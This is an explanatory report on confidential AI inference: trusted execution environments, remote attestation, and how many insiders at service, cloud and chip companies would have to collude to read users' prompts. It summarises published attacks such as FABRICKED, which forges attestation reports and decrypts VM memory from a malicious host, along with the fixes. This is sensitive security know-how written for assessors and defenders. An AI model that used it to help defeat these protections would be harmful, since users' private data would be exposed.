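# Insider collusion against confidential computing and remote attestation

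## What confidential inference promises, and whom it still asks users to trust

Confidential inference means running an AI model on a remote server so that the server's operators cannot read what users send to it. Inference is the process by which a trained model computes an answer to a prompt. Small models can run on a phone or laptop, but larger ones need data-centre hardware. A user who wants help with private messages, emails or photos may therefore have to send them to someone else's machines.

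Up to three organisations are involved in providing such a machine. The service operator runs the inference service, the cloud operator owns and runs the machines, and the chip vendor designs and certifies the processors. One company may fill two or all three of these roles. The user's side consists only of the client, the device or program that decides whether to send data.

The main services now running are these:

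- Apple runs Private Cloud Compute for requests too complex for the device itself; it began in 2024 on Apple's own processors and, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, since June 2026 has also used Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres, where Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.
- Google runs its Gemini models for personal assistance features in Private AI Compute, which Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes as a combination of AMD-based protection and Google's own AI chips, called TPUs.
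- Meta runs Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries, and is now bringing it to its AI glasses, as the journalist Pogorelec reported in *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (2026).
- Businesses can rent the components and build a service of their own on Google's Confidential Space, Amazon's Nitro Enclaves or Microsoft's Azure confidential VMs, the three offerings that Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide, takes as its examples.

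The companies make absolute promises. Apple says in *Private Cloud Compute*, its announcement of the original service, that user data is not "accessible to anyone other than the user — not even to Apple". Google uses almost the same wording. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, are less convinced. They argue in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that the new hardware has not reconciled AI features with encrypted messaging.

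### Why ordinary encryption leaves prompts readable

*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), a paper by the field's industry body, the Confidential Computing Consortium, distinguishes between data in transit over a network, at rest in storage, and in use by a processor. Ordinary encryption protects data well in transit and at rest, but data in use is harder to protect.

An encrypted messaging server passes along ciphertext that only the recipient's device can decrypt. Apple points out that users get their privacy precisely because the server cannot compute on the data. A language model, however, has to compute on the prompt to produce an answer. It does this through a long series of matrix multiplications between the numbers that represent the prompt and the numbers that make up the model (its weights), and this arithmetic needs the actual values.

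Cryptography offers ways around this in theory. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. Multi-party computation splits a task among several independent providers, each of which sees only blinded data, so all of them, or a large share, would have to collude to recover the prompt. Consultants at the security firm NCC Group, which Google hired to review its service, considered both techniques. They concluded in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) that neither is practical, because the techniques can handle a small job such as producing a digital signature, but a modern inference task requires millions to billions of times more computation.

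The prompt therefore exists in readable form somewhere in the data centre, and in a conventional service many people are in a position to access it. Apple lists some of the ways this can happen. A load balancer, which spreads incoming traffic over the servers, may log thousands of decrypted requests while an engineer troubleshoots. A software update may add logging that nobody outside can detect. An administrator with emergency access may copy user data while backing up a failing server. Users have no way to check an operator's promise that none of this happens.

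### What a trusted execution environment adds

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's administrator, operating system and hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones). The Confidential Computing Consortium defines a TEE as an environment in which unauthorised parties cannot view or alter the data in use and cannot alter the code that processes it.

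On a CPU, the isolation relies largely on encrypted memory. An administrator who copies the machine's RAM gets ciphertext. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect an entire virtual machine this way, making it a confidential VM. SEV-SNP also guards the page tables, the records that link a virtual machine's memory to physical memory. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* explains that this removes the hypervisor from the virtual machine's trusted components. The hardware also switches off debugging features, which would otherwise let an administrator watch the program run. Protecting a whole virtual machine also places its operating system and background services inside the protected area, along with any flaws they contain.

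Most of the arithmetic happens on a GPU or another accelerator, which is separate from the CPU, so the prompt has to cross from one device to the other. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design in which the accelerator has its own TEE and only it can decrypt the prompt, while the CPU forwards the ciphertext. In another design, both devices have a TEE, and the CPU's TEE decrypts the prompt and re-encrypts it for the accelerator. Apple's service on Google Cloud protects both devices, with Intel TDX on the CPU and NVIDIA's equivalent on the GPU, according to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). If the accelerator has no TEE, designers can attach it to the CPU's TEE and let the prompt cross unencrypted, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe as "not airtight".

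Buyers should also look closely at the links between accelerators, because large models run on many accelerators at once and Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave those links out of their analysis. Google's claim that its TPU platform has properties "comparable to a typical TEE" deserves similar scrutiny, because Google designs both the chip and the platform, and the comparison rests mainly on its own account.

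The industry does not claim that a TEE is unbreakable either. The Confidential Computing Consortium says the aim is to make access by the machine's owner no longer "economically or logically viable", and it leaves prolonged physical attacks and tampering during chip manufacture out of scope.

### The path of one request

A remote user cannot see whether a server has a TEE. Remote attestation is meant to solve this by having the TEE prove to a remote party which hardware it is and which software it loaded. The steps below are typical, though services differ in who checks the proof.

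First, the operator loads the inference software, and the hardware computes a measurement of it. The measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if anyone changes the software even slightly. Before the client has learned anything, the user is already relying on the people who wrote and built the software, and on the hardware to measure it correctly.

The verifier, the party or program that will judge the attestation report, then sends a fresh challenge. The hardware signs the challenge and the measurement with its attestation key, a secret key that the chip vendor or the cloud operator has certified. The report commonly also includes a public key whose private half stays inside the TEE. If the signature is valid, the client can conclude that a holder of a certified key signed this measurement. The user has to trust that the attestation key never left genuine hardware,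 because anyone with a stolen copy could sign a valid report for a machine with no protection.

The verifier then checks the signature, makes sure that the report contains the challenge (otherwise someone could replay an old one), and compares the measurement with a list of approved values. Who plays this part varies a good deal:

- With Apple, the user's own device does the comparison, and it accepts only software that Apple has entered in a public log.
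- With Meta, according to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), the check compares the measurements with a ledger that a third party keeps.
- In Google's Confidential Space, business customers can use a separate verifier service from Intel, which NCC Group's *Public Report* covers.
- In Google's Private AI Compute, as Anderson and colleagues describe it, an internal Google system called Borg Prime checks the report, and the user's phone relies on the result.

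A successful check shows that approved software was running on certified hardware when the report was made, but not that the software is harmless. A hash identifies a program without describing what it does with a prompt, so somebody has to inspect the software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that even after inspection, if one party builds the final version alone, the others cannot be sure that it matches the source code they read.

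A successful check leads to an encrypted channel or the release of a key. Apple's device encrypts directly to keys that belong to the servers it has checked, and Meta's app uses a temporary key to open a session tied to the attestation. Other services, including Google's, add a key management system that holds the decryption key and lets only an approved TEE use it. In Google's service, the phone holds a fixed public key. A system called Keystore holds the private half and decrypts for a front-end server only if that server presents a token from Borg Prime. The phone can verify that the other end can use the right key, but the user has to trust that only approved software can use it, which means trusting Keystore, Borg Prime and the staff who can change either.

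The client then sends the encrypted prompt. Load balancers and other machines along the way carry it but have no key to decrypt it. The prompt becomes plain text again inside the TEE, where the user depends on the hardware to isolate it and on the software not to leak it.

Finally, the model's answer travels back encrypted to the client, which decrypts it. In Google's service, the answer passes through another set of protected servers on the way, which filter it for copyrighted content and violations of company policy. The client cannot observe whether the servers delete the prompt. Apple promises to delete it once the response has been sent, and a user's evidence for that is the measurement taken at the start and whatever outside researchers have found in the software Apple publishes.

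### Insiders, breaches and collusion

The user still has to trust the engineers who build the software, the staff who approve measurements or run the key systems, and the chip vendor's employees who certify hardware. An insider is someone at one of their organisations who misuses legitimate access to a system or key. A breach occurs when user data reaches someone the service says cannot see it, or when altered software passes as the approved software.

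A colluding set is a group of people whose combined powers are enough to cause a breach. It is minimal if the group could not cause the breach without every member, and the collusion threshold is the number of people in the smallest colluding set. Suppose a breach requires someone to approve a software release and someone to sign it, and no employee can do both. Each pair of approver and signer is then a minimal colluding set, and the threshold is two. If the company gives both powers to one employee, perhaps to cover a colleague's holiday, the threshold drops to one.

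On these definitions, "no one can read your data" is not literally true of any practical service today. Anderson and colleagues explain that the hardware has to work on unencrypted data, so those who design and build it always keep the power to add a hidden way to get the data out, "whether they want it or not". The promise makes sense only as a claim about which people would have to act together to read the data, and its strength depends on how many there are and whether they share an employer. Three cases need separate treatment.

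**Example – A lone insider**

A company stores its encrypted model weights with a cloud provider. A policy in the provider's key management system lets only an approved TEE decrypt them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that whoever controls the company's administrator account can edit that policy, grant themselves decryption rights and read the weights.

The TEE works as intended throughout, yet a single insider is still enough to defeat the protection. The example concerns model weights, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe services that protect prompts with the same kind of policy. An administrator who could edit that policy would have the same power over users' data.

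**Example – Several insiders against their employer**

When a program crashes, it may leave a copy of its memory for engineers to study. Google removes as much user data from these copies as it can and, according to Anderson and colleagues, puts access to them under dual control, so a second person has to agree.

A curious engineer acting alone cannot get any user data, but two who agree to abuse the procedure could see whatever user data the clean-up missed. This would break the company's rules, and quite possibly the company would not know about it.

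**Example – An organisation acting as a whole**

Google could direct Borg Prime to issue fraudulent tokens to an altered front-end server, which would copy user data to an outside system. Anderson and colleagues describe this as the practical route open to Google "as a whole organization". Internal controls would offer no protection, because the staff who run them would be carrying out the company's decision. The only remaining protection would be the masking of users' IP addresses, which would make it hard to single out one person.

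For its service on Google Cloud, Apple requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors behind any component that could leak user data if compromised. A root of trust is a component or key that everyone has to trust because nothing beneath it can check it. If Apple's requirement holds in practice, a single vendor should not be able to forge the attestation evidence alone, even if the whole company takes part.

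Safeguards that stop any single insider may still fail against a small group. In their review, Anderson and colleagues report that separate procedures stop any single insider from compromising Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware, and they infer that user data is at risk only if Google as a whole decides to expose it. But the procedures are evidence only that an attack needs more than one insider. A handful of colleagues who could together satisfy Borg Prime's procedures might issue the same fraudulent tokens without any decision by management. The review, which took 100 person-days, also excluded the AMD-based platform on which the front-end servers run. Google claims protection against "any single or coordinated insider access" but does not say how many coordinated insiders the design can withstand.

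## Tracing who controls each key and signature

Before anyone can count the insiders a breach would take, they need to know what each insider can do. In a confidential inference service, much of that power lies in signatures. The client accepts a server because a chain of signed statements checks out, and every statement depends on the people who control it. An assessor should start by listing each signature the client relies on, including those it accepts through someone else's verdict, and answer three questions about each one:

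- Who holds the secret key, or can get a system to sign with it?
- Who can change the approved value that the verifier compares with the signed measurement?
- Who runs the verifier?

Strong control over the chip's key does not make up for weak control elsewhere in the system. An insider who can add the measurement of altered software to the approved list does not need the key, because the chip will sign an accurate measurement of that software and the client will accept it.

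### Following a signature back to its owner

In April 2025, the security consultancy CENSUS traced the keys behind a confidential VM with an NVIDIA H100 GPU on Google Cloud. Its paper, *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), reports that Intel fuses two secrets into each TDX-capable processor. Intel keeps one in its own secure device. A small Intel-signed program running outside the confidential VM derives the machine's attestation key from the other secret, which never leaves the chip, and signs the attestation report. Another key, specific to the processor, certifies the attestation key, and the certificate chain ends at Intel's root certificate.

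The cloud operator starts the signing program but cannot alter it without losing Intel's signature. According to CENSUS, only Intel can use the private half of the certifying key, so Intel could certify a different attestation key and clients would accept it. *SoK* (Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues, 2025), a systematic study of confidential VMs in public clouds, instead describes an Intel program on the machine itself using that key. The two accounts differ on where the signing happens, but Intel controls it in both.

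On AMD processors, the assessor must find out which of two keys signs the report. The first comes from secrets unique to the chip, and its reports can carry a chip identifier. AMD derives the second from a seed that it keeps for each cloud operator, and its reports identify the operator instead. Eisoldt and colleagues found the chip-specific key at Microsoft Azure and Google, and the operator-wide key at Amazon Web Services (AWS). The operator-wide key makes it easier to move work between machines, but a client cannot tell from its signature whether requests keep going to one particular chip.

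The GPU has a separate chain that ends at NVIDIA. CENSUS points out that the GPU's report covers the firmware on the GPU but not the driver, which runs in the confidential VM, loads that firmware and sets up the encrypted link to the GPU. A compromised driver could tamper with the link, so the CPU's attestation has to cover the driver. The value of NVIDIA's signature therefore depends partly on whoever controls the software in the VM.

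### What customers of the large clouds can check for themselves

A confidential VM starts in stages, and the hardware usually measures only the earliest one. Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg, in *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing*, a case study for the 2024 SysTEX workshop, turned the stages into a scale:

- **Level 0:** the verifier checks nothing.
- **Level 1:** the verifier confirms that a genuine, up-to-date TEE produced the report.
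- **Level 2:** it also checks the guest firmware, the first program to run inside the VM.
- **Level 3:** it also checks the kernel, the core of the operating system, and its start-up settings.
- **Level 4:** it also checks the rest of the operating system and the applications.

The program that handles users' prompts is an application, so an inference service needs level 4.

**Example – A genuine report for a dishonest system**

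A verifier checks the chip and the firmware but not the operating system. An insider arranges for the VM to load an altered operating system, which sends the hardware a request for a report containing the insider's public key.

The report is genuine and the firmware is the approved version, so the verifier opens an encrypted channel to the holder of that key. The insider, using a machine with no TEE, can then read everything the client sends. Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that a level 2 check adds no protection in this case.

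They then tested the SEV-SNP machines of the three largest cloud operators on 26 March 2024 and gave each two scores. The first applies if the customer trusts the components the cloud operator supplies. The second counts only what the customer can verify independently, by reading the source code and rebuilding it to get the same measurement.

| Cloud operator | Level with trust in the operator | Level without it | What held the second score down |
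|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 4 | 2 | The component that records later stages runs in Amazon's hypervisor |
| Google | 4 | 1 | Customers could not inspect the guest firmware |
| Azure | 4 | 0 | The report dated from start-up and contained no fresh challenge, so someone could replay an old one |

The difference between the two scores is the share of the evidence that customers accept on the operator's word. For the software that reads the prompts, customers had only the operator's word for all of the evidence.

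Eisoldt and colleagues looked at the same three operators a year later and covered more ground: confidential VMs based on SEV-SNP at all three, Google's version based on Intel TDX, and Azure's confidential containers (packaged applications that run inside a confidential VM). They asked whether a customer can tie a report to one particular VM, whether the customer can reproduce the measurements, and which parties the customer still has to trust. In all five offerings the answer to the last question was the chip vendor and the cloud operator. The reasons varied:

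- AWS publishes the source of its guest firmware, and customers can reproduce its measurement. But a closed AWS tool modifies the customer's system image before launch, and the customer cannot get the modified image back to measure it.
- Azure puts a closed-source layer of its own between the VM and the hardware. The customer receives a report that this layer requested at start-up and stored.
- Azure's container service delivers reports directly from the hardware, including a hash of the rules on which containers may run. The program that enforces those rules is closed source, so customers have to trust Azure to enforce them.
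- Google's TDX machines were the only ones whose measurements could identify a particular VM. Google's closed-source firmware records the later measurements.

Both studies assume that the hardware works perfectly and leave out physical attacks and side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like), so their results are close to a best case.

Scopelliti and colleagues found no published reference values for Google's firmware, but noted that Google had just released a checking tool that might raise its score to level 2. CENSUS used the tool in 2025 and matched the firmware measurement on a TDX machine, though part of the firmware's source remained closed. Eisoldt and colleagues say customers cannot reproduce that measurement. The disagreement is probably about what counts as reproducing a measurement. Matching it to a file that Google supplies rules out some tampering by others, but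 only a build from source would show what Google put in the file.

Microsoft has been developing an open-source version of Azure's intermediate layer, but had not yet deployed it when Eisoldt and colleagues wrote. They described Azure Attestation, Microsoft's verifier service, as closed source, but Microsoft's documentation page *attestation solutions* lists available source code among the service's benefits. Customers should ask who may read that code and whether compiling it produces the same measurement as the running service.

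These steps had not closed the gap by October 2025. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, reviewed the market that month and reported in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that no cloud offering of confidential VMs let a customer audit the full start-up chain. Published scores go out of date, so an assessor should repeat the checks on the exact machine type that the service will rent.

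### How the cloud operator becomes a trusted party again

Confidential computing is supposed to remove the cloud operator from the parties a user has to trust. Four components commonly bring it back.

Guest firmware runs inside the TEE, so memory encryption does not protect the prompt from it. The firmware also decides what to load next. If the cloud operator writes the firmware and keeps the source closed, the customer can confirm that the VM runs the operator's current version but cannot find out what that version does. The staff who build the firmware then have power similar to that of the service operator's release engineers.

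A virtual TPM is a software version of a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that records a hash of each start-up stage and signs the record. Customers need something like it to get beyond level 2, because the hardware's launch measurement usually stops at the firmware. When the virtual TPM runs in the hypervisor, as it does at AWS, the people who control the hypervisor also control the record. Azure's arrangement is better because the virtual TPM runs inside the confidential VM, but Azure still wrote its closed-source code and issues the certificate for the virtual TPM's signing key.

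A client that sees only the signed token from a provider-run verifier, such as Google's Borg Prime, relies on whoever can make that verifier sign. Azure runs its verifier inside a TEE so that customers can attest the verifier itself, but when Eisoldt and colleagues examined it, the only value to compare its measurement with came from Azure.

A key management system run by the cloud operator, such as Google's Keystore, has the same effect. ANSSI adds that bringing your own key does not help, because you still rely on the operator to use the key as instructed.

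Using an independent verifier solves only part of this. Scopelliti and colleagues concluded that Intel Trust Authority, Intel's commercial verifier, could not raise any operator's score. Intel can judge a report honestly, but it cannot measure what the cloud operator does not expose, and customers who accept Intel's word on closed firmware have moved their trust to Intel.

A draft standard now gives buyers a vocabulary for this. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, ask who stands between the chip and the party relying on the evidence. They wrote it for MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, and two companies, and MITRE has released it with three annexes for public comment. They distinguish:

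- **silicon-rooted** evidence, where the certificates lead straight to the chip vendor and no online service intervenes;
- **provider-mediated** evidence, where the cloud operator does part of the checking and usually returns a signed token; and
- **vendor-service-mediated** evidence, where the chip vendor itself runs the online service that gives the verdict.

Spina and colleagues expect end users to accept only silicon-rooted evidence by default, because end users did not choose the cloud operator. This is currently hard for AI services. One of the annexes, MITRE's *Provider Attestation Service Architecture* (2026), lists a silicon-rooted path for GPUs on managed cloud offerings only as an item on vendors' roadmaps. A strict user must therefore either treat the GPU's evidence as missing or accept the GPU vendor as the operator of a verifier. The choice of evidence can also decide whether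 a service meets its legal obligations. According to MITRE's *Compliance Control Mapping* (2026), some requirements, including part of the US government's FedRAMP High standard for cloud services, can be met only with evidence independent of the cloud provider.

The term "silicon-rooted" describes who holds the key and who runs the verifier, but not who sets the approved value. Evidence still counts as silicon-rooted when a chip signs an accurate measurement of the cloud operator's closed firmware.

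What users can verify also depends on how much of the evidence reaches them. In the draft, the service operator sees the hashes of every container and the records of what runs. The end user sees the hardware report, an overall verdict and, if the operator chooses, a summary of which software is running. This arrangement suits a company checking its own cloud, but it is much less useful to a user who worries about the company's staff, because the user never sees the values those staff approved.

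### When the cloud operator owns the root of trust

To forge an SEV-SNP or TDX attestation report, a cloud operator needs a stolen AMD or Intel key, a flaw in the chip, or help from an insider at the chipmaker. With AWS Nitro Enclaves, however, Amazon is both hardware vendor and cloud operator, since its Nitro hypervisor creates and enforces the isolation. Eisoldt and colleagues therefore left Nitro Enclaves out of their comparison, because their method assumes that the customer does not trust the infrastructure provider.

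Nitro's hardware vendor and cloud operator have the same management and could receive the same instruction or court order, so an assessor cannot count them as two independent obstacles. An attack that would otherwise require collusion between two companies could be carried out within one. Nitro may still protect customers against a single rogue administrator, and Amazon's internal controls may be excellent.

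MITRE's categories do not fully capture the difference. Amazon is the hardware vendor here, so a certificate chain ending at Amazon could arguably count as silicon-rooted. The same applies to Google's TPUs, which Google designs and runs itself. An assessor should therefore record who owns each root as well as the type of evidence.

### Which attackers MITRE and ANSSI count

An official threat model can exclude the insider who matters most and still look complete. The two models here categorize threats differently, and an assessor who relies on either should check what it leaves out.

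Both list a malicious administrator at the cloud operator and a hostile customer on the same machine as attackers. MITRE's *Threat Model* (2026), another of the draft's annexes, adds four that ANSSI does not list separately. Two of these, outsiders who attack over the network and groups that target industrial plants, matter less here because they are not insiders. The other two are a greater concern for an inference service. One is an insider at the customer who has valid credentials and deploys altered software. The other is a verification service, run by a cloud operator or chip vendor, that an attacker has compromised or coerced into issuing passing tokens. To counter the customer's insider, MITRE proposes that the platform vendor set the approved values for the kernel and monitoring tools, with no way for the customer to override them. This moves control over those values from the customer's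 staff to the platform vendor's staff.

ANSSI goes further on physical access and chip vendors. Its list of attackers includes those with physical access, such as a malicious cloud operator, and anyone at the manufacturer or in its supply chain who can copy the keys stored in hardware. That second group includes attackers who can coerce suppliers. MITRE treats the cloud operator's administrators as possible attackers but relies on the operator's own security controls to prevent physical attacks, which means trusting the operator to guard the machines against its own technicians. MITRE also assumes that the keys for signing attestation reports, processor microcode and software releases are safe.

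MITRE and ANSSI therefore reach different conclusions. MITRE says that users who accept only silicon-rooted evidence rule out the coerced verifier by design, although it adds that nobody has yet formally tested the threat model. ANSSI advises customers who consider the cloud operator hostile not to rely on confidential computing at all, and to choose an operator they trust or use their own hardware. It notes that the simple account of the technology assumes the cloud operator "does not collude with the Manufacturer". Neither document works out how many people such collusion would take.

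For a service that makes an absolute promise to users, ANSSI's list is the better starting point because it includes people who can physically access the machine and people who can certify keys. The assessor should add MITRE's customer insider and coerced verifier to the list.

### The example service

Later sections judge attacks against the following fictional service.

A model company runs an AI assistant on confidential VMs with GPUs, which it rents from a cloud operator. One chip vendor makes the CPUs and another makes the GPUs. The model company's release team builds the server software and the client, and it decides which measurements the client accepts. A separate company runs the verifier, which checks the attestation reports and signs a token for the client. The client then encrypts the prompt to a key that exists only inside the TEE. A relay run by yet another company forwards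 the encrypted requests so that the model company does not see users' network addresses.

The AI company Cohere sells a comparable product, Model Vault Encrypted. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a confidential VM on Intel or AMD processors, an NVIDIA GPU, and Intel Trust Authority as the verifier. Cohere lists the cloud provider among the parties that customers need not trust. But it acknowledges in a note on the same page that the hardware vendor and the cloud platform supply some closed-source firmware and virtual devices, which it counts as part of the hardware vendor's root of trust. If the cloud operator wrote any of that code, its staff belong among the trusted parties, which is why the table gives them their own row.

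| Role | Power | What limits it | Trace its use leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release team (model company) | Builds the server software and client; sets the approved measurements | A second approver; outsiders who rebuild published source code | A new measurement, which outsiders see only if the company publishes every approved value |
| Administrators (cloud operator) | Control the hypervisor, route traffic and choose the machine for each job | Memory encryption and attestation | The operator's internal logs; a chip identifier, if the reports carry one |
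| Firmware team (cloud operator) | Writes the guest firmware and virtual TPM | Published source code that customers can rebuild | A changed firmware measurement; nothing in the hardware's report if the virtual TPM runs in the hypervisor |
| Data-centre staff (cloud operator) | Can touch the machines | The operator's physical security | Access records that the operator keeps |
| CPU vendor | Certifies attestation keys; signs processor firmware | The vendor's internal controls | Possibly none, since a report under a wrongly certified key looks genuine |
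| GPU vendor | Does the same for GPUs; may also judge their reports | The vendor's internal controls | A signed token if its service passes a bad report; otherwise possibly none |
| Verifier operator | Signs the token that the client accepts | A client that also checks the raw report | A token that contradicts the raw report, if anyone keeps both |
| Relay operator | Sees users' network addresses; can delay or drop requests | Has no decryption key | Late or missing requests; none if it only records addresses |

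The power to choose which machine runs a workload is easy to overlook because using it doesn't require breaking encryption. The blogger deeglaze notes in *Move fast, make shit* that a cloud operator with one compromised machine could send the target's work there.

An assessor should fill in the table with the names of real companies and teams, because one organisation may appear in several rows. If Cohere's product runs on AMD processors, the CPU vendor and the verifier operator are different companies. If it runs on Intel processors, Intel fills both roles. A client that also checks the raw report then still relies on keys that Intel certified.

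## Judging attacks by administrators and release engineers

Most of the insiders in the example service never physically handle a server. They approve software, run the hypervisor or manage the network, so they would have to attack remotely. For each attack they could attempt, an assessor should find out which powers it requires, who holds those powers, what the client would see and what trace the attack would leave.

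### Getting altered software accepted

The simplest way for an attacker to read users' prompts is to run server software that copies them, but the attacker must get the client to accept that software. In Google's Private AI Compute, the phone encrypts to a public key. Keystore holds the matching private key and uses it only for a server with a token from Borg Prime. According to Anderson and colleagues, Keystore does not verify the signature on the attestation report and relies on Borg Prime to do so. Borg Prime compares the report with the software image that Google expects, so being able to change that expected image is as useful to an attacker as being able to issue tokens. Borg Prime also issues tokens to the servers further inside the system. Each of these servers generates a key pair at start-up, and the token confirms that the key belongs to a genuine TEE running particular software.

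Suppose a rogue administrator controls the hypervisor on any number of these servers. Memory encryption stops them from reading prompts directly, so they start an altered front-end server. The hardware measures it accurately, Borg Prime withholds the token, and Keystore will not decrypt anything. To get further, the administrator would have to subvert Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware. Anderson and colleagues conclude that one insider fails because separate procedures guard each of the three.

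Google as a whole could still order its staff to issue a false token, since it sets those procedures. Anderson and colleagues consider this power unavoidable for a company that builds its own inference hardware. In their view, relying on Borg Prime therefore weakens users' protection only slightly, and it lets Google reuse its existing security procedures.

An attacker may need to subvert only one of Borg Prime, Keystore and the TPU hardware, so any numerical rating of the service's security should reflect the weakest of the three sets of procedures. The assessment should also cover the Google certification authority that distributes the root key servers use to check tokens, and the time service they use to check whether a token has expired. Someone who could install a false root key might not need to subvert Borg Prime.

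The user would not notice the attack. A Pixel phone's network log records that the phone used Private AI Compute, but not which software handled the request. The evidence would be in Google's internal records. When NCC Group published its review in November 2025, outside auditors could check for a compromise only if Google gave them access to its systems.

**Example – A leak that passes review**

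Google's servers write log messages that engineers read when something goes wrong. To keep prompts out of these messages, Google marks all processing that handles user data and removes variable text from any message that this processing produces.

Google told Anderson and colleagues that the stripping could fail in three ways. An engineer could write code that deliberately avoids it, someone could change the configuration to turn it off, or it could have a bug. Google relies on code review to catch the first two and on automated tests to catch the third, though it does not rule out bugs.

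An engineer who wanted to read prompts would therefore need a colleague to approve the change. But one corrupt insider is enough if the change looks harmless and the reviewer misses its effect. Every later check then succeeds, because the software leaking the prompts is the approved software. This attack leaves better evidence than a false token would, since the code records show who wrote the change and who approved it.

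Google also limits which services the protected programs may contact. This reduces accidental leaks, but Anderson and colleagues note that a malicious program could ignore the limits.

The same attack works against the example service. Two members of the model company's release team could carry it out, one by building the altered version and the other by approving it. The independent verifier would then correctly confirm that the approved software is running.

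The verifier makes a false token harder to use. One of its employees might sign a token for an altered server, but would also need an accomplice who can redirect clients to that server, probably at the cloud operator or the relay.

Anderson and colleagues identify one attack on Google's service that a lone insider could conceivably carry out. The insider compares when a phone authenticates itself with when a prompt arrives to guess who sent the prompt. This would reveal the sender but not the text, and it works poorly when many people are using the service at once. It would also be hard to detect.

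### Exploiting the processor from the host

Every check described so far assumes that the hardware measures software accurately. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that an attacker who controls the host machine's software can break that assumption on AMD processors. The attack requires no physical access to the machine and no access to the victim's software.

An AMD server processor consists of several smaller chips, joined by an interconnect called Infinity Fabric that routes each memory request to its destination. The motherboard's firmware, the UEFI, sets some of these routes whenever the machine starts. AMD does not trust the UEFI, because the motherboard maker or the cloud operator supplies it. A separate security processor, which runs only AMD's firmware, is responsible for enforcing SEV-SNP's rules. It sets up a table that controls write access to each page of memory.

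Schlüter and colleagues found that the security processor did not check whether the UEFI had locked the routes. Malicious firmware could leave them open, and a malicious hypervisor could then misdirect the security processor's own writes, so that the table never took effect. SEV-SNP still reported a successful start. The researchers used this in two ways:

- **Forging attestation.** They started an altered VM and replaced its recorded measurement with that of the approved one. The security processor then signed a report containing the approved measurement. This worked every time.
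- **Reading memory.** After a VM had passed attestation, they switched on its debug mode, in which the hypervisor can ask the security processor to decrypt the VM's memory. Each attempt had an even chance of success. Over 1,006 trials the attack took about two attempts on average and 1.59 milliseconds, and the VM could detect neither the failures nor the success.

A forged launch measurement undermines even a level 4 check on Scopelliti and colleagues' scale, because the records of later start-up stages depend on the firmware that the launch measurement identifies.

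An honest verifier would also accept the forged report. If someone had used this flaw on one of Google's AMD-based front-end servers, an uncompromised Borg Prime would have received the approved measurement and could have issued a valid token. There is no public evidence that this happened, and Google's own controls on host firmware might well have prevented it.

#### Affected processors and AMD's fix

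The researchers tested one Zen 5 processor, an EPYC 9135, on a single motherboard. They had no suitable board for older generations and did not try the attack on rented cloud machines, partly because a mistake could have disabled the machine for good. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the security bulletin for the flaw (CVE-2025-54510 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities), refers to "some Zen 5-based products" but lists fixes for three generations. An assessor should go by the list:

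| Server processors | Generation | Date of fix | Minimum security firmware value in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 7003 | Zen 3 | 2 December 2025 | 0x1D, with mitigation bit 4 |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | Zen 4 | 15 December 2025 | 0x1C |
| EPYC 9005 | Zen 5 | 26 November 2025 | 0x5 |

The last column matters most to a service designer. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* advises customers to ask their cloud provider whether it has installed the new firmware. A verifier can do better by rejecting any report with a value below AMD's minimum. If the verifier sets no minimum, clients will keep accepting unpatched machines.

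Customers had no public reason to set that minimum until AMD published the bulletin on 14 April 2026, more than four months after the first fix. Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge that cloud providers have to learn of a flaw before their customers do so that they can patch it, even though the providers may be the attackers.

AMD rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10, a medium severity. The score reflects a loss of integrity but not of confidentiality, although the researchers showed how to read a VM's memory. An organisation that reviews only high-severity bulletins would have missed it.

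A minimum firmware value works only while the attestation key is secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root seed of the chip-specific attestation key from EPYC Milan, the Zen 3 family in the table. Anyone with that seed could probably sign a report that lists newer firmware than the machine runs.

#### Who could carry it out

The attacker has to control both the host's UEFI and its hypervisor. The UEFI is separate from the guest firmware listed in the example service's table, and a different team may maintain it, so an assessor should ask who can sign and install it. Some motherboards accept only firmware signed by their vendor, which could stop a rogue administrator. However, SEV-SNP does not check whether the motherboard has this restriction, and a cloud operator that designs its own motherboards may hold the signing key.

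Other recent flaws require less of the attacker. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack in which the hypervisor alone can change how Infinity Fabric routes the security processor's memory accesses, so the attacker doesn't need malicious firmware. Giersfeld and colleagues told AMD in September 2025 and published in May 2026. AMD accepted that SEV-SNP is meant to withstand this attack.

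In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) attacked a VM from the neighbouring thread of the same processor core. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* confirms that a malicious hypervisor could corrupt the VM's stack pointer, which tracks where a program stores its working data, and says that mitigations are available. *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, by the server manufacturer Thomas-Krenn, summarises another AMD bulletin about an October 2025 flaw that affected all three generations and let an administrator write to SEV-SNP's access table during start-up.

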